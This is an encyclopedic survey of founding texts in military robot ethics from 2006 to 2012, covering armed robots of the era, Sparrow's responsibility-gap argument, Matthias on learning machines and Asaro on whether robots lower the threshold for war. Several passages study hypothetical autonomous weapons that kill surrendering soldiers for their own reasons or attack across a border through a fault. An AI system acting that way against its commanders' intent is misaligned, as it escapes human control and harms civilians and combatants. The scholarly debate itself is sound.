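# Founding Texts of Military Robot Ethics, 2006 to 2012

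## What prompted the first texts, and who wrote them

Military robot ethics is the study of what armed forces may let robots do, above all whether a robot may kill, and who is responsible when one kills wrongly. A small group of philosophers, roboticists and defence analysts wrote the first sustained works on the subject between 2006 and 2012, during the American-led wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Those wars had made armed drones routine, and soldiers were using thousands of small robots to deal with roadside bombs. Almost none of these machines picked its own targets. The group wrote mostly about a weapon they expected, the autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human decisions once switched on. Some of them called it a "killer robot" or a "lethal autonomous robot".

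Like an autonomous weapon, a remotely operated weapon has nobody on board, but it fires only when a distant human decides. The military describes this difference using a "loop" that runs from sensing to firing. People are in the loop if they must approve each attack, on the loop if they can only supervise and veto, and out of the loop if they play no part once the weapon is running.

### The machines and who fired them

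The best-known armed robot of the period was the Predator, an aircraft made by the American firm General Atomics. According to Campa (2019), in *De Bello Robotico*, it flew reconnaissance from 1995, carried Hellfire missiles from 2001, and had logged 170,000 flight hours by July 2006, some 80 per cent of them in combat. The Predator could steer itself to GPS coordinates but could not launch a missile by itself. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) wrote in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, that an operator in Nevada or Germany decided whether to fire, under a practice called "eyes on target" that required the operator to have the target in the sights and see no civilians there.

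SWORDS, made by Foster-Miller, was a tracked ground robot that weighed about 150 pounds and could carry a machine gun, a grenade launcher or anti-tank rockets. It could also navigate by GPS, but a soldier fired its weapons from a safe distance.

The US Navy had been putting the Phalanx on ships since 1980, long before the debate began. It is a 20 mm gun with its own radars that shoots down missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. In automatic mode, its computer searches for targets, tracks them, assesses the threat, fires and checks whether it has hit, all without waiting for a sailor. In this mode the Phalanx fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, but it caused little alarm because it only reacts, and it shoots at missiles over open water. The Army later set up a land version in Iraq to stop rockets and mortar shells, and Lin and colleagues pointed out that fragments of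 a destroyed missile could fall on civilians there.

Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun, to replace manned posts in the Demilitarized Zone, the fortified strip between the two Koreas. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) described its low-light camera, built-in machine gun, and software that distinguishes people from animals. The software did not have to tell friend from foe, because the South Korean army presumed that anyone who entered the zone was an enemy.

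Lin and colleagues wrote, without citing a source, that either a soldier or the robot itself could decide to fire Samsung's sentry gun. Samsung denied in 2007 and again in 2010 that the robot could do so. Human Rights Watch (2012) called the gun a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon and said it fires if a human grants the command. Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, compares the conflicting accounts. Part of his evidence for an automatic mode is a 2007 remark by the head of the Samsung team that the decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes "should" to imply that the robot can make that decision. This inference relies heavily on one word, and he concedes that outsiders cannot be sure. By his dates, development began in 2006 and the first reported test in the Demilitarized Zone came in 2010, so the gun that the early texts cite as a working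 example was probably still close to a prototype. The Phalanx was therefore the only one of the four machines that everyone agreed could fire on its own.

Land mines also go off without anyone's approval. Lin and colleagues granted that a mine might count as autonomous but refused to call it a robot, because a pressure switch does nothing that resembles thinking. If a mine were a robot, they said, a trip wire would be one too.

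### Bombs, budgets and Congress

The most immediate pressure came from improvised explosive devices, the home-made bombs that insurgents buried beside roads. These had caused over 40 per cent of US casualties in Iraq since 2003, according to figures that Lin and colleagues quote. Official statistics were hard to find, so they also cite press reports that the United States had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan and that these had neutralised 10,000 such bombs by 2007. Dabringer's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010) is a volume of interviews that opens with a chapter he wrote with the US Navy engineer John Canning. Dabringer writes in the volume that American forces had almost no bomb-disposal robots when the Iraq war began. The technicians counted each mangled robot returned for repair as at least one life saved. Nobody could verify this estimate, but it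 explains why hardly anyone in uniform wanted fewer robots. The number of unmanned aircraft in US service rose from 167 in 2001 to over 7,000 in 2010.

None of this required a machine that fires by itself, but the cost of personnel pushed in that direction. Personnel is typically the largest cost over a weapon system's life, and a Predator needs an operator just as a rifle does. Canning and Dabringer describe an effort to move from one operator per machine to one operator for many. A person watching a dozen robots can hardly aim for all of them, and Canning and Dabringer expected a push for machines that could use their weapons autonomously.

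A third pressure predated both wars. Section 220 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 106-398*, the defence authorisation act of October 2000, made it "a goal of the Armed Forces" to field "unmanned, remotely controlled technology". A third of the deep-strike aircraft fleet was to operate without crews by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The act gave $100 million to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for demonstration programmes with the armed services.

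The definitions at the end of the section narrow both goals. "Deep strike" meant the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft plus at least 30 unmanned aircraft able to penetrate working air defences. The ground vehicles were only those the Army would buy through Future Combat Systems, its programme for lighter brigades of crewed and uncrewed vehicles on a shared network. The Pentagon cancelled that programme in 2009.

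The U.S. Congress set goals for remotely controlled systems, although its definition of an unmanned system also covers autonomous and semi-autonomous ones. Later accounts overstated these goals. Lin and colleagues called them mandates, under which a third of all ground combat vehicles "must be unmanned". An Italian newspaper article that Campa summarises went further and reported that the American forces aimed to have a fleet one-third unmanned before 2015. The stronger wording made robot weapons look like a legal duty with a deadline, which lent urgency to the ethical debate.

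The Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap* for 2007 to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics", according to Lin and colleagues, who gave this gap as a reason for their own report. They also pointed to soldiers' conduct. In 2006 the US Army Surgeon General's Office had surveyed troops in Iraq about battlefield ethics, and the results were bad enough that some people wondered whether a machine might behave better. Armed robots had already malfunctioned, in one case fatally.

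### The rules the authors applied

Most of the writers judged robots by just war theory, a philosophical tradition much older than robots that asks when a state may start a war (*jus ad bellum*) and how it may fight one (*jus in bello*). The first part includes just cause, last resort and whether the good a war achieves outweighs the evil of waging it. Lin and colleagues cite the 1969 "Soccer War" between Honduras and El Salvador as failing this last test, because it was a massive war over a small wrong. They illustrate the second part with the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed Vietnamese villagers. The soldiers who took part committed a war crime whether or not the United States was right to be in Vietnam. Theorists usually treat the two parts as independent because politicians answer for starting a war and soldiers for how they fight it. Some add a third part, on conduct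 after a war ends.

The worry that leaders will go to war more readily if machines are lost instead of soldiers falls under *jus ad bellum*, while the worry that a robot will shoot the wrong person falls under *jus in bello*.

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customary rules that govern conduct in armed conflict, including the Hague and Geneva Conventions. Two of their rules appear in nearly every text. Discrimination, or distinction, is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians. An army may bomb an enemy base even if cooks and doctors work there, but it may not target them, and it should attack when few of them are present. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. For example, a commander may not destroy an apartment block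 with families inside to stop one sniper.

Lin and colleagues define proportionality a little differently, as using no more force than the goal needs. An army could use artillery to clear a hillside, for example, but never a nuclear weapon. This definition is closer to what lawyers call necessity, and it is easier for a machine to apply, because the least force needed to take a hill can be calculated, while deciding how many civilian deaths the hill is worth requires a judgement that data on weapon effects cannot provide.

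Law also applies to a weapon before anyone uses it. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would break international law, and US military lawyers carry out a similar review under Pentagon instructions. Once a weapon is in the field, its use is also subject to the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when and how it may use its weapons in a given mission.

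### The authors and their funders

The writers were few and knew one another. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, of Monash University in Australia, published *Killer Robots* in 2007, and the philosopher Peter Asaro, later of the New School in New York, published *How Just Could a Robot War Be?* in 2008. Patrick Lin and Keith Abney, of California Polytechnic State University, wrote the Navy-funded report with George Bekey, a retired professor of engineering and computer science.

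The roboticists disagreed. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology argued that autonomous military robots could be made to behave ethically. He set out this view in a 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, expanded it into a book in 2009, and restated it in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield attacked such hopes in a series of articles starting in 2007. In Italy, Gianmarco Veruggio, who coined "roboethics" for the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, led the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* of 2006. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist in Dortmund, approached the subject through arms control in *Preventive Arms Control for Uninhabited Military Vehicles* (2009).

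Canning, who came from the defence world, wrote *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* (2006). Peter W. Singer of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wrote *Wired for War* (2009). Armin Krishnan, who taught security studies at the University of Texas at El Paso, wrote a book also called *Killer Robots* (2009).

Military institutions funded much of this work. Arkin did his 2007 study for the US Army, and the Office of Naval Research supported Lin and colleagues with two awards. The Austrian defence ministry published the volume by Dabringer, a historian at an institute of the Austrian army's Catholic chaplaincy. Veruggio's Roadmap came from a European research network funded by the European Commission. Sparrow, Sharkey and Asaro held university posts.

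The study by Lin and colleagues does not read like a brief written to suit its funder. They thanked Sharkey, Sparrow, Arkin and Canning for discussions, credited Asaro with help on their legal chapter, and set out objections from three critics of robot war before answering them. But they also wrote that their purpose was "not to encumber research on autonomous military robotics", and a study with that purpose gives more room to how to introduce such weapons responsibly than to whether anyone should introduce them.

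In 2009 four of the critics, Altmann, Asaro, Sharkey and Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which called in its mission statement for talks on limiting military robots. In 2012 the debate spread beyond academia. Asaro published *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* in the journal of the Red Cross, and the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued against a ban in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*. In November, Human Rights Watch called for a ban in its report *Losing Humanity*, and the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomy in weapons.

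### The main texts, by date and kind of argument

Several of the titles and dates below come from *The Ethical Autonomy Project*, a bibliography by the Center for a New American Security.

| Year | Text | How it argues |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Veruggio, *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* | Expert report: maps problems across all of robotics, weapons included |
| 2006 | Canning, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* | Engineering design: proposes how forces could use armed machines |
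| 2006 | US Army Surgeon General's Office, survey of troops in Iraq | Survey: records what soldiers and marines said of their own conduct and views |
| 2007 | Sparrow, *Killer Robots* | Philosophical argument from a condition of just war |
| 2007 | Arkin, *Governing Lethal Behavior* | Engineering design: turns the laws of war into control software |
| 2007–08 | Sharkey, articles | Technical criticism: compares promises with what sensors and software could do |
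| 2008 | Asaro, *How Just Could a Robot War Be?* | Philosophical argument from just war theory |
| 2008 | Lin and colleagues | Expert report: combines engineering, ethics, law and risk assessment |
| 2009 | Arkin, book | Engineering design, at full length |
| 2009 | Altmann, *Preventive Arms Control for Uninhabited Military Vehicles* | Arms-control analysis: considers limits before deployment |
| 2009 | Singer, *Wired for War* | Book built on interviews |
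| 2009 | Krishnan, *Killer Robots* | Survey of law, ethics and technology |
| 2009 | International Committee for Robot Arms Control, mission statement | Political declaration |
| 2010 | Dabringer | Interviews with the field's own authors |
| 2010 | Arkin, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* | Comparison of robots with human soldiers |
| 2012 | Asaro, *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* | Legal and philosophical argument from human rights |
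| 2012 | Anderson and Waxman, *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* | Legal and policy argument |
| 2012 | Human Rights Watch, *Losing Humanity* | Legal analysis in support of a political demand |
| 2012 | US Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 | Policy: gives orders to the department |

Grouping these texts by kind of argument is more useful than grouping them by author or date, because the kind of argument determines what would count against a text. The same few people appear throughout: Asaro wrote philosophy, helped with the Navy-funded report and co-founded the arms-control committee. Date order mixes different sorts of claim that happened to appear in the same year. If Sparrow is right that just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, better cameras do not affect his case; a critic has to attack the premise or show that someone is responsible. Sharkey's doubts about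 sensors concern the machines of his day, and better machines could overturn them. Arkin's design shows that a programmer can write legal rules into a control system, but only trials could show whether the system would follow them in a crowded street. A survey of soldiers is evidence about soldiers, and the declarations are evidence of what their signatories wanted. Judging whether the signatories were right requires going back to the arguments they relied on.

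## Sparrow's argument that no one could be held responsible

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a human did it. His example is an uncrewed aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers. The soldiers have laid down their weapons, made clear that they want to surrender, and pose no immediate threat. To rule out the usual excuses, Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion about orders, and that the machine knew the situation and the likely consequences. The machine also had reasons for the attack. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden, or it wanted to frighten other soldiers who were watching, or to avenge robots that the enemy had destroyed. None of these would justify the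 killing, and a human pilot who acted on them would face a war crimes charge.

He considers three candidates for blame: whoever designed or programmed the weapon, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine. He rejects all of them. He does not number his steps, but they come to this:

1. An armed force fights justly only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes. It may not use a weapon that typically leaves nobody to answer for them.
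2. A fully autonomous weapon makes its own choice of whom to kill. Its programming and its orders influence this choice but do not determine it.
3. It is unjust to hold people responsible for choices that they could neither control nor predict, so neither the programmer nor the commander can justly answer for what the weapon does.
4. To be morally responsible, a thing must be open to punishment, and to be open to punishment it must be able to suffer.
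5. No machine in prospect can suffer in the way that punishment requires, so the machine cannot answer for the killing either.
6. There is nobody else to hold responsible.

Conclusion: it is unethical to use fully autonomous weapons in war.

The argument does not depend on how often robots would commit such crimes. Robots that killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do would still fail the test if nobody could be held responsible for the civilians they did kill. Better software does not solve this problem and may even strengthen the argument, because a more capable machine is more plausibly making its own decisions.

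### Why someone must answer for each death

The moral force of Sparrow's argument comes mainly from the requirement that someone be responsible (1). He means moral and legal responsibility, which is more than causing a death. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who based the limits on warfare on respect for persons, and argues that the least we owe our enemies is that someone answer for the decision to kill them. If nobody does, we treat them "like vermin". He adds that the relatives of those killed are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were.

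He also has a practical argument, which should persuade people who care only about consequences. The rule of discrimination cannot govern an attack unless the attack can be attributed to a person. If nobody is responsible for war crimes, prosecutors have nobody to charge, and he expects this to have disastrous effects on how armies fight. He leaves open whether responsibility is one of the rules of *jus in bello* or a precondition for applying them.

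Accidents do not refute the requirement that someone be responsible for deaths in war. In any war some deaths will be nobody's fault, and Sparrow regards these as regrettable failures to live up to justice. He objects to weapons that by their nature typically make it impossible to find a responsible person. He thinks anti-personnel mines and weapons of mass destruction have this problem, because the people who use them take no responsibility for deciding who dies.

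### The programmer and the commander

The weapon was presumably not supposed to bomb people who were surrendering, so its designers might seem responsible. Sparrow agrees that they are to blame if they were negligent, but gives two reasons why they otherwise might not be. First, they may have warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a force that uses it anyway takes on the responsibility. Second, and more important to Sparrow, a system that learns from its experience and surroundings may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

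Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, and Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that some shells will miss their target and is responsible for the people they kill. If autonomy only made a weapon hard to predict, an officer who ordered the use of a robot would be responsible in the same way.

Sparrow thinks that an autonomous weapon differs from artillery because it chooses its target. On the artillery model, an officer would become less confident of hitting the intended target as a weapon became more autonomous, yet people expect smart weapons to be more reliable than dumb ones. He argues that, at some point, punishing the officer means punishing him for a decision he did not control. Sparrow admits that the sense in which the machine "could" have attacked something else remains "somewhat mysterious". This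 is a large admission, because his whole case for treating a robot differently from a howitzer depends on the machine having such a choice.

The manager of the Army's Future Combat Systems programme insisted to Sparrow that a person would approve each attack. Sparrow accepts that this would avoid the problem in the short to medium term but doubts that it would last. Air combat may soon leave less time than a human needs to decide. The enemy can jam or attack the link between a weapon and its operator. Once one country fields weapons that need no approval, the others will have a strong incentive to follow. In a 2010 interview for Dabringer's volume, Sparrow called the military's assurances a "politically expedient fiction".

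He also doubts that having a human pull the trigger would settle who is responsible. Engineers were already working on cockpit systems that would interpret radar data and show the pilot each object as an icon, marked as probably friend or foe. A pilot who shoots at an icon is relying on the computer's classification, and if it was wrong, it is unclear how much of the blame is the pilot's. This worry applies to much simpler machines than the one that bombed the column, because it arises whenever someone relies on a computer's report that they cannot check.

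### Whether anyone could punish a machine

Sparrow tries to explain why most people find it hard to take seriously the idea of putting a robot on trial. He argues that to call someone responsible is to say that blame or praise, and therefore punishment or reward, would be appropriate. A murderer who escapes is still guilty because punishment would be appropriate if the police caught him. But if we cannot even imagine punishing something, it makes no sense to call it guilty.

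Sparrow thinks that nothing we do to a robot counts as punishment unless the robot suffers, and suffers in a way that moves us. We could do things that look like punishment, such as docking its wages if it earned any, locking it up, sending shocks through the electrodes it uses to sense damage, or, for the worst crimes, destroying it. But a grieving relative would not be satisfied to learn that the robot's gears were short of oil, or that it could no longer go online to play chess. For it to be punishment, we would also have to feel, if we later found that a different weapon had dropped the bomb the robot was punished for, that we had seriously wronged the robot and owed it recompense.

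A machine that met this standard would be a person in the moral sense. Its owners would have to grieve for it as they grieve for human soldiers, which would defeat the purpose of sending robots to war instead of people. Sparrow believes that no machine will ever meet the standard, but his argument requires only that none will in the foreseeable future. A robot could make very complex battlefield decisions in a fraction of a second, with more tactical knowledge than any human, and still be unable to suffer.

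### The comparison with child soldiers

Sparrow uses the example of child soldiers to explain how a machine could be independent enough to relieve its commander of responsibility but not independent enough to bear any itself. Child soldiers make real decisions, and the adults who send them into battle do not control what they do there. Yet children do not understand the full moral meaning of their actions, so it would be wrong to punish them as if they did. When they kill civilians, he writes, nobody is responsible for the deaths.

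The comparison also shows that the problem is the capacity to choose, not unpredictability. A child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height. But the child could choose not to kill, and that possibility weakens the commander's responsibility for the death.

Sparrow therefore describes a range, with things that have little or no autonomy at the bottom. These can cause deaths, but a person is always responsible. Full moral agents, who answer for themselves, are at the top. Between them are beings whose actions are their own but who cannot be blamed for them, and the boundaries on both sides are blurred. He thinks robots could easily enter this middle region but would have great difficulty moving beyond it.

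Sparrow says that in practice we could insist on blaming the officer anyway, and this changes his conclusion. In his abstract, he calls the use of such weapons unethical. By the end of the paper, he concludes that it is unfair either to the people the weapon may kill or to the officer who takes the blame. Unlike the stronger version, this milder one is open to the reply that an officer might agree to take the blame.

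### Matthias and machines that learn

Three years before Sparrow's paper, Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) reached a similar conclusion about machines in general. It starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, which means they must know the relevant facts, be able to decide freely, and have had other options. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user by describing in the operating manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

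Machines that keep learning while in use disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can argue that the method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias makes the same point about a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor, and about a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and injures a child.

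Matthias traces how programmers lose control through successive methods of programming. A programmer who writes every line can inspect and correct every line, so each error is the programmer's responsibility. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting its connections, and nobody can tell from those connections what it has learned, so testers can only feed it inputs and observe the outputs. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error while in use, so its designer has to permit mistakes. Genetic programming produces programs by variation and selection, so the designer does not write the program that runs. Some machines also act where their designer cannot observe them, and Matthias mentions missile targeting systems in passing. He argues that showing a system does well on average does not solve the problem, because the system can still make the particular error that someone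 has to answer for.

Matthias called the result a responsibility gap, a class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible. Sparrow's premise about control (3) is very close to this, and later writers often cite the two papers together. But Sparrow does not cite Matthias in any of his 53 notes, so there is no evidence that he drew directly on Matthias's work.

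Matthias and Sparrow disagree about what creates the responsibility gap. For Matthias, it is enough that a machine learns in use, even if it has no desires or purposes. Sparrow mentions learning too, but his argument requires a machine that makes its own decisions. They also draw different practical lessons. Matthias thinks giving up learning machines is unrealistic, so law and morality will have to adapt. He points out that we already accept some losses as nobody's fault and share the cost through taxes and insurance. This works well enough for a lost rover, but when an army kills prisoners, their relatives can be compensated and still not know who decided on the killing or why. An army can also do without a particular weapon more easily than a society can do without computers.

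### How much autonomy the argument needs

Sparrow opens his paper with real weapons. One is LOCAAS, a munition that the US Air Force was developing to search an area of 33 square miles, identify targets and choose among three warhead settings. His argument does not cover these weapons, because he concludes that existing autonomous weapons are comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray, for which commanders can be held responsible.

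Sparrow made the scope of his argument explicit in the interview for Dabringer's volume. He said that when a person fires a remotely operated weapon, that person is responsible. A machine that reacts automatically should be treated like a landmine, however sophisticated its computer, and responsibility rests with the people who placed it, ordered its use or designed it. The argument of *Killer Robots* applies only to a machine that we would want to say had itself decided to kill. He said that no military robot of the time came anywhere near this, and that whether any ever would depended on progress towards genuine artificial intelligence.

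Sparrow's argument covers only weapons with a will of their own, which narrows it a great deal. The Phalanx ship gun is autonomous in the ordinary sense but has no will of its own, so on Sparrow's landmine model the people behind it are responsible for what it hits. The same would be true of a ground robot that picked out human targets with pattern-recognition software. The argument would not apply even if a general deployed thousands of such robots, though other objections might, for instance that the robots could not tell soldiers from civilians.

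Sparrow therefore faces a dilemma. If the weapon is only a mechanism, its commander can be held responsible and there is no gap. If it really makes decisions, it starts to look like something that could itself be responsible. Sparrow answers that the weapon could fall between these two cases, where he also places child soldiers. Children show that human beings can fall there, but children are conscious, they care about things, and their choices matter to them, which is a large part of why we regard those choices as theirs. A machine that cannot suffer lacks much of this. Someone who thinks that decisions require a mind will say that the machine is always only a mechanism and that its commander is always responsible.

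Sparrow adds to the difficulty in a note, where he says that the robot need not have its reasons in mind as thoughts. It might weigh battlefield factors in a calculation, and an observer might describe the result as its reasons. The observer would then be taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the "intentional stance", explaining a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Sparrow also says that designers could well give a weapon goals such as preserving friendly forces or attacking enemy morale. But if the bombing of the column follows from goals like these, the people who chose them and did not rule out killing prisoners look negligent, and he already accepts that negligent programmers are to blame. The case seems to leave nobody responsible mainly because the reader imagines the robot as a vengeful human pilot.

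Sparrow's treatment of landmines raises a similar problem. In 2007 he cited them as weapons that violate the responsibility condition, but in 2010 he used them as his model of a weapon for which people remain responsible. Another note in the 2007 paper suggests how weapons of mass destruction might both violate the condition and leave someone responsible. We hold the user responsible because he should have expected to kill non-combatants and because there is no other plausible candidate, and Sparrow suggests that neither reason may apply to an autonomous weapon. But an officer who knows that a weapon chooses its own targets, sometimes wrongly, should also expect wrongful deaths. The only remaining difference would be that the machine is another candidate for blame, which Sparrow himself rejects.

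Hellström's *On the moral responsibility of military robots* (2012) classifies battlefield robots by their degree of "autonomous power" to identify those that raise questions of responsibility, and treats the ability to learn as decisive. This brings the discussion closer to Matthias, whose responsibility gap does not require a machine with a will of its own and could therefore arise much sooner.

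### The first replies

Peter Asaro presented *Robots and Responsibility from a Legal Perspective* at a workshop in Rome in April 2007, only months after Sparrow's paper appeared. His approach is best read as an alternative to Sparrow's, and it challenges the premise that people cannot fairly answer for what they did not control (3). Courts do not always require such control. A manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defective product, and an employer for what an employee does at work, although neither wanted or foresaw the harm. In another paper on robot ethics, Asaro suggests that legal theory may be the best guide to distributing responsibility in complex systems of people and machines, and he warns against treating robots as moral agents prematurely. He also said in a press interview, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Legal Issues with Robots*, that product liability law mostly applies to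 such systems "as it always has". Lin and colleagues discussed a related idea, robots as legal "quasi-agents", in their Navy-funded report.

Sparrow can accept all this for a machine of the landmine kind. In the interview for Dabringer's volume, he said he expected armed forces to end up imposing strict liability on the commanders of machines that really decide, which means holding them responsible whether or not they were at fault. He said that if armies used such weapons, we would have to insist on it, but he still worried that it was unfair. Today, a commander whose soldiers commit a crime can show that they disobeyed and that he did everything feasible to prevent it, and the blame then passes to the soldiers, but if a robot commits the crime, there is nobody else to take the blame.

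Sparrow has the stronger argument about punishment. Paying damages for a faulty product is very different from going to prison as a war criminal, and criminal courts normally require proof of a guilty mind. Liability law would compensate victims and give manufacturers a reason to be careful, but it would not show that anyone deserved blame. Asaro's *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* also describes liability and culpability as closely tied to moral responsibility, and in his interview for Dabringer he wanted to keep humans in the loop partly because this makes it clearer who is morally responsible.

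Borenstein (2008), in *The Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, expected the military to transfer decision-making power to robots in increments. This suggests an objection to the premise that the weapon's choices are its own (2). At each step, somebody who knows how the robot behaved after the previous one decides to let it do more, and that person can answer for the decision. Sparrow's remarks about child soldiers contain a possible reply, that whoever conscripts a child is responsible for the conscription but not for what the child does in battle. This reply works less well for robots because an army can test a robot thousands of times, change it and test it again before deploying it. The people who deploy it therefore know far more about it, and have had far more influence over it, than an officer who hands a rifle to a child.

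In their book chapter *Responsibility for military robots*, the Delft philosophers Lokhorst and van den Hoven (2012) also resisted Sparrow's conclusion. Of his premises about the machine, the most open to attack is that punishment requires suffering (4). Sparrow concedes in a note that if the purpose of punishment is to reform offenders, it may not need to make them suffer. On that view, engineers could retrain a robot that had bombed prisoners or take it out of service, probably more reliably than a prison reforms people. But manufacturers also recall cars with bad brakes, and nobody concludes that the cars were responsible for the crashes. Correcting the robot prevents further crimes but does not establish who was responsible for the one already committed. A critic who makes this argument must still show that some human is responsible or give up the requirement that someone must be (1).

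Consent offers another way to find a responsible person. Sparrow argues that respect requires someone to "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible", which are different things. An officer could accept responsibility before a mission for whatever the robot did, and Arkin's design includes a "responsibility advisor" meant to make that acceptance explicit. Later critics have extended this idea, proposing that a person of high enough standing could take responsibility in advance for everything such a machine does. Because the officer volunteered, this would answer the complaint that he is treated unfairly. It is less clear that it would satisfy the relatives of the dead, who want to know who decided on the killing and why, because the officer could tell them only that he had agreed to take the blame.

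Sparrow has since moved to a different argument. In *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2016), he explained that his earlier work had assumed a machine whose own agency interrupts the commander's responsibility. He now wanted to consider weapons for which we would still say that the commander did the killing. He objected that a commander who kills with them does not stand in a relation of respect to the people he kills, though he granted that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention and could change. Because the newer argument does not need a responsibility gap, it applies to much simpler weapons than the argument in *Killer Robots* does.

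More recent critics have questioned whether responsibility has to rest on one person. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, treats responsibility as something people can share within institutions. He would prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop, but argues that some with a human on the loop may be morally acceptable under restrictive conditions.

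## Would robots make wars easier to start?

Sparrow's argument concerns killings in a war already under way. Peter Asaro's *How Just Could a Robot War Be?* (2008) also discusses how robots would affect the decision to start one. Asaro worked from the version of just war theory in Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the standard modern account. He worried that leaders who could send machines would have one less reason to hold back, because they know voters dislike seeing their soldiers killed.

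### The political cost of war

*Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2022) quotes the main passage of Asaro's argument. A government that has decided on war has to persuade its citizens, and in a democracy this matters most when many of them think the war is not worth fighting. Much of the persuasion concerns how many of their own people will die, and voters care about soldiers' deaths even if the soldiers volunteered. Politicians have therefore learned to prefer relatively safe ways of fighting and to pay for technology that lowers the risk to their own side. Asaro thought much of the moral resistance to robot soldiers came from the prospect that leaders could more easily drag an "unwilling nation" into a war.

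Several writers of the period feared that robots would make wars easier to start. Noel Sharkey wrote in 2008 that the "body-bag count" was one of the greatest inhibitors of military action. Lin and colleagues listed a lower threshold for war among the risks of military robots, since fewer American lives would be at stake. Sparrow (2010) suspected that governments saw robots as a way to fight long wars without losing support at home, and Singer's 2009 book describes a public cut off from the wars fought in its name.

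The worry bears on two conditions of *jus ad bellum*, proportionality and last resort. Proportionality here covers the harm done by the war as a whole, including harm to the enemy's civilians. Leaders who care mainly about their own country's dead will see little harm in a robot war, even if it kills as many foreigners as a war fought by soldiers. Last resort is the duty to try reasonable alternatives before fighting. Sanctions and negotiations are slow, and they look worse next to a war that does voters no harm they notice.

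### Whether this is special to robots

Very little in Asaro's threshold argument depends on robots. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo with crewed aircraft, which flew high to keep their pilots safe. Blanchard and Taddeo cite Walzer's complaint that this moved too much of the risk onto civilians, and other critics' view that bombing was not yet a last resort. If the threshold argument counts against robots, it also counts against cruise missiles, stealth aircraft and body armour, yet hardly anyone wants soldiers to go without armour so that politicians will hesitate to start wars.

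Asaro seems to have accepted this. In a later interview, *Military Robots and Just War Theory* (2010), he described military robots as small steps beyond weapons that people already accept, and said that nobody has to prove autonomy is a "qualitative leap" in order to question them. According to a magazine account that appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Peter Mario Asaro*, his 2008 paper found robot soldiers neither completely acceptable nor completely unacceptable under Walzer's theory. That position is reasonable, but it means that the worry about making wars easier to start is not specific to autonomous weapons, since a Predator flown from Nevada already keeps its pilot out of danger.

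Robots do differ from earlier weapons in one way that Asaro mentions in the interview. Bombers can destroy a town but cannot hold it, so a leader who wants to rule a hostile population needs many soldiers, who may be killed or refuse orders. Robot armies would let a small group dominate a larger population, or commit genocide with fewer human collaborators. Asaro credits the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the idea that this makes robot armies potentially more insidious than atomic weapons. The need for other people's cooperation constrains dictators as well as elected leaders. This argument is stronger than the one about casualties because body armour does not remove that need. But it requires ground robots that can police a city, which did not exist in 2008.

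### A war that nobody decided to start

Just war theory assumes that somebody decides to go to war. A legitimate authority must declare the war and have a just cause. Asaro's 2008 paper also considers machines that start a war by accident, a case where the theory is hard to apply. If a patrolling robot crosses a border because of a software fault and kills the guards on the other side, its owner has committed what looks exactly like aggression, though nobody in the government intended it.

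If a robot malfunctions and attacks another country, that country may surely destroy it. Whether it may go further depends mostly on what the robot's owner does next. If the owner shuts down its other robots, admits the fault and pays compensation, the other country has little reason left to fight. If the owner keeps the ground the robot has taken, it becomes responsible for the attack as its own act. But a government that had planned the attack could also blame a malfunction, and the victims know they cannot inspect the software to check, so an honest explanation may fail to stop the war. Arms-control writers made accidental escalation one of their reasons for limiting such weapons.

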